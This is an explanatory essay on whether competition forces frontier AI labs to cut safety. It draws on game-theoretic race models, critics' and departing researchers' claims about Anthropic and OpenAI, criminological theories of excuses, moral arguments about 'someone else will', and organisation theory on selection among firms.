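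*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares restraint by one lab with restraint by all during the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule limiting how much computing power they put into research lengthens the period to 69 months and cuts the chance to about 4%. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down part of the way, so this helps, but much less than the common rule would.

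These figures aren't evidence of how strongly competition pushes real labs. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into research, then set the strength of competition in the model high enough to make them do so. Labs that raced because their leaders enjoyed it would also put half their computing power into research, and anyone using this method would still attribute that to competition.

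### When waiting pays

*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma*, the Axios article discussed earlier, may have used the wrong comparison. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give a way to tell. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. They say that a lab cooperates if it keeps its investment in safety at an acceptable level, and defects if it doesn't. If a lab thinks its rival will cooperate with probability $p$, it does better to cooperate when

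$$pa + (1 - p)b > pc + (1 - p)d.$$

Here $a$ is a lab's payoff if both labs cooperate, $b$ if it cooperates alone, $c$ if it defects alone, and $d$ if both defect.

Let $a = 3$, $b = 0$ and $d = 1$. If the payoff from exploiting a careful rival is $c = 4$, the condition fails for every value of $p$. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which a lab would race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back. If $c = 2$, the lab cooperates whenever it thinks its rival is more likely than not to cooperate. Trust can then solve the problem, but in a prisoner's dilemma somebody has to change the payoffs, for example with fines or the threat of retaliation in later rounds.

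In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms advancing a technology that could cause a disaster and end both firms' profits. When the risk is low compared with the profit from going further, each firm continues whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, each firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops too.

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would back a pause if he could be sure that all his rivals would join it. He said, "I think so." Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed that he would prefer it. Taken at face value, these answers fit the case where trust would be enough for labs to pause, because a lab in a prisoner's dilemma would want its rivals to pause while it carried on. But a lab leader risks nothing by saying this when nobody expects the other labs to stop.

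In this model, whether firms stop racing depends on how much they trust each other and how quickly they see each other's decisions. If they see decisions immediately and each knows that the other is rational, they always stop by a definite point. If they are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, both may race until disaster strikes. They certainly will if each thinks the other is too likely to be a fanatic who will never stop. When trust is moderate, seeing decisions sooner can make things worse, because each firm is then tempted to wait until it sees the other stop.

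Stopping is permanent in that model. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets firms slow down, pause and restart, which is closer to what labs are debating. Each of two firms chooses a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment. The safe level of capability rises as safety research advances, at a steady rate $g$ that is below full speed. There is no risk while the more capable of the two firms' models is at or below the safe level. Above that level, a disaster can strike at any time, and the risk rises or stays the same as the gap widens. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate $\alpha$, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate $\beta$.

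Under a rule called pacing, a firm that is behind races to catch up. The leader races to a chosen distance above the safe level, then pauses until either its rival or the safe level catches up. It chooses the distance that maximises its own profits, and that distance may be zero. Firms that are tied pause if they are a little above the safe level, then advance with it once it reaches them. If the safe level is too far behind, the leader never pauses.

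Whether self-interested firms keep to this rule depends mainly on how dangerous racing is. The authors measure that with an "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the safe level worth exactly what it is worth under the real, changing risk. They compare it with two cutoffs, $(1 - g)(\alpha - \beta)$ and $(1 - g)\alpha$. With $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ and $g = 0.5$, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1:

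| Effective hazard | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | They race, and permanent pacing cannot last |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Either racing or pacing can last, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 1 | Pacing can last, but a race in which both always go at full speed cannot |

A firm that slows alone from full speed to $g$ gives up profit growth of $(1 - g)\alpha$. When both firms slow to $g$, each gives up only $(1 - g)(\alpha - \beta)$, because its rival's slowdown partly offsets its own. In this example, the risk therefore has to be twice as high to make a firm slow down alone as to make it slow down with its rival.

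The paper gives an example in the middle band, with an effective hazard of 0.9, where the leader is slightly ahead and its rival never slows. If the leader paces until its rival catches up and then races, its expected profits are 0.3396 times its current profit. If it races from the start, they are 0.3448 times its current profit. So the leader races, to avoid a loss of about 1.5%. The numbers were chosen to fall in the middle band, so 1.5% is not an estimate for any real lab, but it shows that a firm in a model of this kind may race to avoid even a small loss. The rival forces the leader to race only in the sense that waiting would reduce the leader's expected profits, and the leader is unwilling to give up any.

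Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain. If $g$ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Patience generally helps too, because the greatest dangers of a race come later. One way the firms can hold each other to pacing is by threatening to race forever if either speeds up.

That threat is weaker if firms can hide their work. Suppose rivals see a model only when its developer releases it, six months after building it. With $g = 0.5$, a firm that secretly went at full speed would gain a lead of three months of full-speed work before its rival could react. In the middle band, pacing then lasts only if the delay before rivals find out is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the labs could shorten it. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit may therefore matter more than one would expect from their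 low cost, provided that they tell rivals, directly or indirectly, how fast each lab is moving. They would still only make pacing possible, because in this version of the model two firms that each expect the other to race will both race, however short the delay.

Whether greater danger makes firms more careful depends on what the loser gets. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a firm in second place still earns profits that a disaster would destroy, which gives it a reason to be careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner gets nearly all the reward and everyone shares the catastrophe. In that race, a higher risk widens the range of conditions under which firms deploy as fast as they can, even though they expect to lose by it, because they have too little to protect by holding back.

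### The assumptions behind "forced"

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with a close and hostile rival has almost no room for safety. That conclusion rests on four assumptions:

1. The winner takes all, or nearly all.
2. Safety costs speed.
3. Nobody makes a developer pay for the harm it causes.
4. Customers don't pay more for a safer product.

Askell and colleagues discuss all four, and the two-team model can show roughly how much each one matters.

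**Winner takes all.** If second place is worth having, enmity is lower and the leader has more room for caution. Being first often brings advantages, according to Askell and colleagues, such as customers who find it costly to switch and early access to scarce staff and hardware. But later companies can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some scholars think this often matters more. The race may also never end. Anthropic's revenue comes mostly from models less than six months old, which suggests that a lab that falls behind loses income quickly but can win customers back with its next model. Companies that compete repeatedly also have more reason to cooperate, because each can punish the other later.

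The assumption that the race has a definite end is much more plausible if AI progress is sudden enough to give one company a lead of many years. In 2019, Askell and colleagues called the case for such an end speculative. People who expect AI to build its own successors soon are likely to find the case stronger, and they will think that losing even one round could leave a company permanently behind.

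**Safety slows a team down.** Some precautions take very little time, and some save it, as when a test catches a flaw that would have taken longer to fix later. Suppose that each unit of safety lowers a team's score by $k$ rather than by 1. By the same derivation as before, the leader's safety level is $D/(ke)$, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and maximum enmity, halving $k$ from 1 to 0.5 raises the leader's level from 0.2 to 0.4. So research that makes precautions faster lets a leading lab take more of them, even if its rivals are as close and as hostile as before. Such research doesn't help with precautions that consist of waiting.

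The original model has no liability, so a team that causes a disaster loses no more than its rival does. If that team also had to pay a penalty as large as the prize, the leader's safety level would rise from 0.2 to 0.7, given a lead of 0.2 and maximum enmity. The follower could still overtake with a safety level just under 0.5, but it would then be about as likely to pay the penalty as to win the prize, so it would have no reason to try.

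Real liability is weaker than this. Askell and colleagues note that a company can't pay out more than it has, and that courts may struggle to trace some harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, to any one developer. After a large enough disaster, there might be no working courts. *Strategic Preemption* reaches the more hopeful conclusion that well-designed private liability can deter unsafe deployment even when the risk is existential, but the liability would have to affect a company's decisions before the disaster.

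**The model has no customers who pay for safety.** Customers who prefer safer products lower $k$, the handicap that safety imposes. If there are enough of them, $k$ becomes negative and competition pushes safety up. But they have to be able to tell which product is safer. Askell and colleagues compare AI to aviation software, which passengers cannot inspect. Customers could wait to see which products fail, but by then a catastrophe might already have happened. They also have little reason to pay to protect strangers.

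The four assumptions explain why fierce competition does not produce the same result everywhere. Drug companies gain a lot from getting to market early, but they generally don't race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and customers together make unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them. If they are right, a lab that blames competition for an unsafe release is leaving out part of the cause, because its rivals can gain from neglecting safety only when the law and the market don't penalize them for it.

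### How much room a lab has

The models support a limited version of the labs' claim. A lab has more freedom to choose when its lead is larger and its rivals are less hostile, so "we could not wait" is more believable from a lab with a desperate rival a few days behind than from one with a comfortable lead. Determining which description fits requires evidence about particular labs and dates. Real people may also act differently from what the models predict. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a study with human players, emphasises the player who is losing.

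None of these models includes a lab that accepts a worse result for itself because waiting is the right thing to do. A team in the Armstrong model always takes the option it values more, however small the difference, so its rivals can "force" its choice by making the alternative very slightly less attractive. Askell and colleagues say the usual assumption that companies care only about profit is a worst case that they do not find plausible. They add that treating companies as if they care only about profit can make it true.

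Labs can also create hostility themselves. If the leaders of a trailing lab convince their staff and investors that the front-runner's victory would be a disaster, they raise their own lab's enmity. In the two-team model, this forces the front-runner to cut its precautions, which makes it more like the reckless rival they warned about.

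## The critics' case that necessity is invoked selectively

Some critics think that AI companies helped start the race they now describe as a constraint, and spent years intensifying it. They also claim that the companies cite rivals when they want to loosen a rule but ignore those rivals when restraint suits the companies, that the race is less close than the companies say, and that the people who call it unavoidable tend to profit from it.

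*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the charge that people in the West increasingly use the story of a race with China "to justify progress at all costs", and that many prominent figures who tell it "stand to benefit from it directly". Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, made the point to people still working at the labs. "Should you put your head down because 'it's happening anyway'", he asked, or call for different conditions? Nolan (2026) quoted his post in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*.

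### Who started it

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the risks of talking about a race from the risks of an actual race, such as developers cutting corners. The talk can do damage even if nobody is racing yet, because people who believe it may start. But Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted that the talk partly reflected real changes, including competition between companies for a small pool of researchers.

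In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up, according to a New Yorker account cited in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. One of the officials later concluded that it was just a sales pitch.

The Transformer article draws on a forthcoming paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others. It gives an example of how talk of a race can become self-fulfilling. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant pointed out that the new American AI plan opened by declaring a race for global dominance. The participant said this made it very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules.

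Distrust between American labs may work the same way. Zarkesh, a researcher who left Anthropic around September 2026, wrote in an open letter that the company keeps pushing AI forward largely because it doesn't trust anyone else to lead. He fears that this gives Anthropic an incentive to think badly of its rivals, especially OpenAI's Sam Altman, according to ITHome, a Chinese technology site. If he is right, Anthropic's low opinion of OpenAI comes partly from its need for a reason to stay ahead.

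Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, thinks Anthropic also makes the race more respectable: "if they're building AI, that makes it okay for anybody to build AI" (quoted in Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*).

The founding of OpenAI and Anthropic strongly supports the critics' claim that the labs helped start the race, though no one knows how much slower AI would have developed without them.

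### Rivals that matter only sometimes

In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Two years earlier he had jogged around Tiananmen Square in what Transformer calls a publicity stunt to court the Chinese government.

Companies also draw opposite conclusions from the same race. Anthropic wants the United States to restrict sales of advanced chips to China so that China doesn't get ahead. Nvidia, which makes the chips, argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Each company's account of the race supports the policy that suits its business.

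In February 2026, Anthropic loosened its safety policy, citing its rivals among other reasons. But it held back its Mythos model from February to June. According to the blog Tech Trenches, Amodei later wrote that the delay probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic also refused some military work that OpenAI was ready to take within hours.

What happened fits two readings. A critic could say that competition seems to constrain Anthropic only when it is writing promises. Anthropic could answer that a company may be able to accept one four-month delay without being able to promise delays of any length in advance.

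To prove that a lab invokes its rivals selectively, a critic would need two decisions where restraint would have set the lab back against its rivals by about the same amount, and where the lab cited those rivals in one but ignored them in the other. The February rewrite and the Mythos delay don't meet that test, because nobody knows how long the old policy would have made Anthropic wait.

### How close the race is

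Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2025 paper *The most dangerous fiction* challenges the idea that the United States and China are racing for decisive supremacy in AI. Transformer sets out much of the evidence. China's most comprehensive AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on getting AI into ordinary industries. In its five-year plan, released in March 2026, China says only that it will explore ways to develop general AI. The government also hasn't made a concerted effort to centralise computing power, which a serious state project to build AGI would need to do. Zhipu AI, one of the Chinese companies whose leaders do want AGI, has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI.

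Most of this evidence is about what the Chinese government wants. But an American lab that says it can't wait may be worried about Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, which can take its customers whether or not the government believes in AGI. Chinese companies have come close to matching American labs' models with much less money. Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, cites Hugging Face figures that put Chinese models at 41% of that platform's downloads, more than American models.

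Critics of race rhetoric also tend to agree that American companies are racing one another. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* calls the contest with China a fiction but, in the same passage, describes a real race to AGI, mostly between companies based in the United States. So even if the critics are entirely right about China, that does not refute the labs' main commercial excuse, which is that they have to compete with one another.

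*Against racing to AGI* (2025) went further and denied that a race to AGI was under way, though it counted most of the industry's leaders among those who wanted one. That denial was hard to maintain by September 2026, when current and former staff at the leading labs were publicly describing a race.

The critics have a better argument about the size of Anthropic's lead. If the company was several months ahead of its competitors in the spring of 2026, it could have spent several weeks on safety and stayed ahead. It may no longer have had that lead by the autumn.

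### Who gains from saying so

OpenAI's submission to the Trump administration on AI policy mentions China more than 30 times, according to Transformer, and cites the need to beat China as a reason to relax copyright limits on training data. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the survival of the free world was at stake in the race to AGI and called for a trillion-dollar building programme. Shortly afterwards he launched a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. It now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

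These investments look bad, but someone who sincerely believed Aschenbrenner's essay would have made them too. The Transformer article grants that some people who warn about China have legitimate concerns. It also discloses that Transformer's main funder has close links to Anthropic, so the critics have such ties too.

### What departing staff said

The researchers who left Anthropic in 2026 could see more than outside critics can. They give the critics only partial support.

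Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, resigned in February and said his team constantly faced pressures "to set aside what matters most", according to Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning 'world is in peril'* (2026). Those pressures could have come from competitors, but also from ordinary deadlines or office politics.

Coxon came closer to the critics' view. He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help to justify pushing ahead. But he also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, although he worried that it would have to later. He had worked at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before any of his shares vested, so he had nothing to gain from talking up the company's value. He still held shares in OpenAI.

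Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August, wrote in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety because "the cost of falling behind is too high". This is almost exactly what the labs say. But he also wrote that AI is "technology that we are choosing to build".

Benton's two views are consistent, because "we" in the second refers to a group much larger than a single company. He thinks the companies could restrain themselves together if they had political backing and legal cover, though he says such an agreement could currently expose them to antitrust liability. On his account, a lab may be right that it can't slow down alone, but the industry as a whole can't use the same defence.

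Samuel Marks, who still leads a safety team at Anthropic, said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. He was speaking for himself, not the company. Only the fear of worse competitors is a moral argument for continuing, and the critics suspect that companies cite it in public when their main reason is commercial pressure.

### How people excuse what they believe is wrong

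Criminologists have a theory that could explain how a lab might invoke necessity selectively without lying. In *Techniques of Neutralization* (1957), Gresham Sykes and David Matza argued that young people break rules they accept by learning excuses that suspend the rule for the occasion. Many delinquents feel guilt and admire honest people, so Sykes and Matza rejected the idea that they live by an opposite set of values. They thought the excuses often come before the offence and make it possible.

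They described five techniques. The examples from an AI lab are invented:

| Technique | What the person tells himself | How it might sound at an AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of responsibility | Outside forces made me do it | "Our rivals left us no choice" |
| Denial of injury | I did no real harm | "Our most capable models are also the best behaved" |
| Denial of the victim | They deserved it | "Anyone with security that weak was asking for trouble" |
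| Condemnation of the condemners | My accusers are worse | "People who want to regulate us are helping China" |
| Appeal to higher loyalties | I did it for my friends | "Democracies have to get there first" |

Nolan reports that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to claim that safety and capability don't inherently conflict, because more powerful models seem to follow their users' intentions better most of the time. Transformer reports that the head of the American Edge Project, a lobbying group that Meta funds, said politicians who called for more regulation were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign.

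In 1981 another criminologist, William Minor, added the "defence of necessity". A person who sees an act as necessary need not feel guilty about it, even if he thinks such acts are generally wrong. This defence fits the labs better than any of the original five, since their leaders say openly that racing is dangerous.

The philosopher Joseph Heath applied the theory to companies in *Business Ethics and Moral Motivation* (2008). He argued that people in business who do wrong usually know the rules and are no greedier than anyone else, but have persuaded themselves that the rules don't apply to their case. Large companies make this easier because they divide a decision among many people, none of whom feels responsible for all of it. Heath also discusses the excuse that "everyone else is doing it", which comes naturally in a competitive market.

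The theory undercuts a popular defence of the labs, that their leaders are obviously sincere. People only need to neutralise a rule that they accept, so executives would need an excuse only if they thought AI was dangerous. Their fear may be real. Albergotti, who has covered technology companies for years, thinks that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark "aren't faking it". Coxon says that executives express more fear in private than in the press, according to Yeni Şafak's article *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*.

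The theory's weakness is that it fits true claims of necessity as well as false ones. Someone who breaks a window to escape a fire also says he had no choice. In 2005, Shadd Maruna and Heith Copes reviewed five decades of research on neutralisation and found little firm evidence for Sykes and Matza's view that the excuses come before the offence.

### Telling an excuse from a sincere report

A lab leader who says "we had no choice" may be lying, may have talked himself into it, or may be right. If he is lying, a private memo in which he wrote that the lab could easily wait would expose him. Self-deception is harder to detect because he believes what he says, and the best clue is often a question he never tried to answer.

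William Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years, wrote a set of principles that can serve as a test. He says that you are racing when you do something that would otherwise be bad because you think it is better for the world that you win than that someone else does. Sometimes, he thinks, that is justified. But a person who means it should behave in certain ways, and his principles suggest several signs that a lab doesn't mean it:

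- It never checks how close its rivals are, or keeps citing a rival that has fallen behind. Saunders calls this racing your own shadow.
- It has no written conditions for leaving the race, or ignores them when they arise.
- It hasn't seriously tried alternatives such as negotiation, which cost little compared with racing.
- It never asks how much worse the world would be if its rival won, or whether the answer has changed.

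Saunders says he saw no serious attempt to live up to these principles while he was at OpenAI. He later gave the company partial credit for one unsuccessful attempt at an alternative to racing.

On this test, Anthropic does better than the critics suggest, but only moderately well. It has published conditions under which it would delay a model, though they don't cover the case where a careless rival is close behind. Its record on negotiation looks weaker. In December 2026, Zarkesh was still urging Amodei and Altman to spend more time talking to each other. Two chief executives who believed that only coordination could save them might have been expected to talk often already. Fear of antitrust law may partly explain why they didn't.

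The Israeli business paper Globes suggested that until companies specify which test results would make them postpone a product, outsiders can't easily judge how much weight they give to safety when it conflicts with business. If a lab names those results in advance, others have a way to tell when it is making excuses.

### "If we don't, someone else will"

Suppose a lab sincerely believes that a rival would build the same dangerous system. Does that make it all right to build it?

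In 1973, Bernard Williams imagined a chemist called George who needs work and is offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons. If George refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. If only consequences count, George should apparently accept. Williams thought this reasoning left out an important fact, that George would be acting against his deepest commitments.

The argument is weaker for AI labs than for George, because a lab that releases a model doesn't stop its rival from releasing one too. George's laboratory has only one job, so if he takes it, the other chemist can't.

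Take Larch, the hypothetical lab. Suppose that its new model has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, and that a less careful rival's model has a 3% chance. If Larch's release kept the rival's model off the market, it would cut the risk from 3% to 2%. If both models come out and their risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is

$$1 - 0.98 \times 0.97 \approx 4.9\%.$$

In that case, the world is more dangerous than if Larch had stayed out, even though Larch is more careful than its rival. To offset its own 2% risk, Larch would have to reduce its rival's risk from 3% to about 1%, for example by setting standards that the rival copies. Larch adds less risk if both models would help the same criminals in the same way, because the risks overlap. But "someone else will" justifies the release only if Larch replaces something worse or improves it, and labs seldom show that they do.

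Jonathan Glover examined arguments of this kind in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He imagined a hundred bandits who raid a village where a hundred villagers each have a bowl of a hundred beans for lunch. Each bandit eats one villager's lunch. The next week the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes one bean from every bowl instead. No villager could notice the difference any one bandit makes, but the villagers still go hungry.

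Glover concluded that people should count their share of a harm even when it is too small to notice by itself. If five labs each bring dangerous AI forward by three weeks, each can call its contribution trivial, but the world has lost about three and a half months of preparation time.

The argument also works only if it matters who wins. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher and co-founder of AI Impacts, compared an ordinary arms race with one in which everyone dies whoever finishes first, where a fast rival is almost no reason to hurry. She also disputed the idea that people can't resist a valuable technology, citing cases such as biologists' moratorium on some early genetic engineering. Her argument about racing is strongest against labs that admit they don't know how to control what they are building, as Hubinger has said of Anthropic. A lab that had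 solved the control problem when its rivals hadn't would have a much better reason to race.

"Everyone's doing it" is a slightly different defence, which appeals to the unfairness of being the only one to suffer for behaving well. Ronald Green, in *When Is "Everyone's Doing It" a Moral Justification?* (1991), argued that competitors' conduct can sometimes justify a company in doing something otherwise undesirable. He proposed five conditions for when it does, which depend largely on how much harm the company would suffer by refusing and how much it would cause others by joining in.

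Competitive pressure might excuse a lab for matching a rival's slightly exaggerated advertising. It is a much weaker excuse for a lab whose own head of alignment research puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Saunders suggests that a company should impose serious risks on others only if the benefits are perhaps ten times the costs and independent people have reviewed the case. Avoiding a loss of market share wouldn't come close to meeting that standard.

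### Self-serving claims can be true

The critics are weakest when they treat a lab's motive for claiming necessity as proof that the claim is false. A company with a lot to lose by slowing down would say that competition prevents it from doing so whether or not that was true, so its statement is very little evidence either way.

A lab that helped start a race can't necessarily leave it, because its rivals may keep going if it stops. Altman's talk in 2017 of a Chinese Manhattan Project may be a good reason to blame him for the race, but it may be useless for predicting what would happen if OpenAI stopped now.

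The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* concluded that Hubinger's public agreement with Coxon exposed "not hypocrisy but a trap", because nobody inside the labs believes they can stop alone. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the warnings are fake, but it doesn't answer the charge that the belief is convenient and that few people have tested it. If everyone at the labs merely assumes that they can't stop alone, somebody should test that assumption.

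Globes more usefully argues that managers can truly fear AI and still put revenue first in a particular decision, so they should be judged by what they give up. It holds that competition explains why slowing down is hard but doesn't relieve companies of responsibility for carrying on.

### The suspicion that calls to slow down are commercial

Other critics think that when a lab asks for a slowdown, it is trying to hold back its competitors.

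David Sacks, an investor who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Clark in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Albergotti. (Regulatory capture is when an industry gets the government to make rules that serve the industry.) Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported him, as Business Standard reported. Sacks, who had by then left the White House, told them to "stop pretending" that their motive was purely altruistic. He also said they didn't need anyone's permission to slow down, a point that critics of the race also make.

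Chinese commentators made a similar charge. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, told Global Times that the leading companies wanted "to convert short-term tech leads into lasting institutional barriers". Liu Dian of Fudan University said that established companies could afford audits and safety tests that smaller ones would struggle to pay for. Global Times also pointed out that Anthropic was buying enormous amounts of computing power and preparing to sell shares while it asked everyone to slow down.

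Anthropic's behaviour fits this suspicion, but it also fits the labs' own explanation. A lab that thought slowing down alone was pointless and a lab that only wanted to hold back its rivals would both call for a joint slowdown and keep going until they got one.

Tech Trenches argues from timing, noting that Amodei's September essay came ten days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and that he announced a delay to the next model eleven days after the company's shares began trading. Its author admits to having no proof that anyone planned this, but says none is needed. Proof is needed, because Anthropic was so busy that autumn that most dates fell close to a major event. From September 12 to November 30, 69 of the 80 days were within eleven days of at least one of four events the blog mentions: the Opus release, the listing, the publication of the prospectus on October 26, and another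 model release on November 9. Dates chosen at random would probably have produced the same pattern.

These critics have interests of their own. Sacks has invested in Meta, Amazon and xAI, according to Transformer. The analysts in Global Times object to American limits on chip exports, which Amodei supports and which hurt Chinese labs. Having an interest isn't enough to discredit them, since almost everyone in this debate has one.

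The details of the rules that labs ask for would be better evidence. Globes suggests looking at whether the rules would apply only to the most dangerous systems, whether their cost would be proportionate to the risk, and whether small companies could get their models tested. If Anthropic lobbied for rules that a start-up with a harmless model couldn't afford to follow, that would count heavily against it. Backing a limit that cost the leading labs more than anyone else, and continuing to back it after it began to hurt the company, would count in Anthropic's favour.

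## Organisation theory on whether managers or surroundings decide

AI labs say their rivals determine how careful they can be, while critics say the labs' own leaders do. Economists and sociologists have had much the same argument about firms in general since at least 1950. Environmental determinists roughly agree with the labs. Proponents of strategic choice are closer to the critics, and add that a firm's leaders also partly shape its surroundings.

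Astley and Van de Ven (1983), in *Central Perspectives and Debates in Organization Theory*, distinguish two kinds of determinism. In one, managers work out what their surroundings require and adapt the firm to it, so they have little choice. In the other, firms can't adapt much, and those that don't suit their surroundings close. Competition would make a careful AI lab careless under the first kind, whereas under the second the lab would stay careful and go out of business.

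### How markets could decide without anyone choosing

The economist Armen Alchian gave the classic version of the selection argument in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). A manager can't know in advance which decision will earn the most, because each one could turn out in many ways. Alchian argued that economists can still predict what kinds of firm will prevail. Firms do different things, for good reasons or bad ones, and only those that make a profit survive. After a while the survivors suit their conditions, whatever their managers intended.

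Armen Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they had picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon the only people still driving are on that road, and they look wise even though they chose it by luck.

The same thing could happen to safety. Suppose half of 100 software firms test their products for a long time and the other half rush. Each year 20% of the careful firms close, but only 5% of the hasty ones. After five years about 16 careful firms and 39 hasty ones remain. The careful share has dropped from 50% to 30%, although no manager has changed anything.

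Alchian pointed out that asking managers about their decisions wouldn't reveal this kind of selection among firms. If wages rise, every businessman may truthfully say he hasn't cut his workforce. The average firm will still come to use less labour, because firms that use a lot of it now have higher costs and fail more often. In the same way, the AI field could become less careful even if every lab leader could honestly say that competition had never changed their lab's safety practices.

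But in Alchian's argument, a firm only has to make a profit to survive, not the largest possible profit. If Larch, the hypothetical lab, gives up 8% of its revenue to finish its tests and still makes money, it survives. A lab that depends on investors' money can run losses for years, but it has to keep investors confident that it will make a profit later.

A firm's survival also depends on how it performs relative to its competitors. The prize goes to the fastest firm, Alchian wrote, "even if all the competitors loaf". If every lab tested for six more weeks, the delay wouldn't put any of them behind the others. This supports the labs' claim that a rule for everyone would solve a problem that one lab can't solve alone.

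Survivors can also misjudge why they survived. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins, and each pair stops when the player who lost the first toss draws level. Alchian estimated that if they tossed once a second for eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, though the standard formula gives nearer 80. In each of those pairs, one player would have led for the whole decade by luck alone. Similarly, a lab's success after racing doesn't prove that racing caused it.

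Another economist, Sidney Winter, later objected that selection is weak wherever competition is weak. He also thought that firms will struggle to learn from others that succeed without knowing why.

### Firms that cannot change

In 1977 the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman founded population ecology, a research programme based on selection. They studied populations of organisations much as biologists study populations of animals. Each type of organisation depends on a niche, a combination of resources and constraints that can support it. When the niche shrinks, organisations of that type die out and new types emerge elsewhere.

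This argument works only if organisations can't easily change. Hannan and Freeman argued that money already spent, precedent and internal politics keep them as they are. In *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology*, Singh and Lumsden (1990) state the central claim that organisations face strong inertia once founded, so populations of organisations change largely through births and deaths.

In 1984 Hannan and Freeman argued that competitive selection favours inertia in organisations. Customers and other outsiders prefer organisations that do the same thing reliably and can account for what they did. That requires settled routines, which are hard to change, so the organisations that survive tend to be the ones that have become rigid.

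Population ecologists would therefore expect a lab founded on caution to stay cautious and perhaps shrink. Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in 2026, which looks more like adaptation. But Hannan and Freeman claimed strong inertia only for an organisation's core features, and nobody has settled whether a safety policy is a core feature.

The evidence for population ecology comes from industries with many firms and long records. In *Research*, a summary of his career, Hannan lists studies of car makers, banks, newspapers, restaurants, labour unions and semiconductor manufacturers, among others. Many researchers replicated the finding that young organisations fail more often than old ones. In 1994, however, Hannan and two colleagues showed that the pattern reverses once researchers allow for changes in size. Young organisations apparently failed more often because they were small.

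In the project closest to AI labs, Hannan and his colleagues followed nearly 200 young technology companies in Silicon Valley. Changing the basic terms of employment badly disrupted companies and made them more likely to fail. A lab that recruited its researchers by promising caution might run a similar risk if it dropped the promise. This is only an analogy, because the research was about employment, not safety.

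According to Astley and Van de Ven, population ecologists concede that selection works much better on small, powerless organisations than on large ones with political connections. Large firms seldom go out of business because they can spread across several markets and move money out of a declining one, whereas a small firm usually depends on a single niche. The companies behind the leading AI models are mostly large and well connected, so they are the kind of firm that selection affects least.

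### Why firms in one field grow alike

Firms in the same field often resemble one another more than efficiency requires. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell gave three reasons. Governments and powerful partners impose the same demands on every firm. Managers who don't know what works copy organisations that seem successful. And professionals who trained in the same places and move between the same employers bring the same ideas of good practice.

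Alchian had already explained that copying appeals to managers because it spares them from making decisions of their own, which become "inexcusable" if they turn out wrong. He wrote that people who depart from the usual rules get a reputation as innovators if they succeed and look reckless if they fail. People would probably blame the chief executive of a lab that paused alone and lost its customers, but they would be more likely to call the lab unlucky if it had raced along with everyone else and failed.

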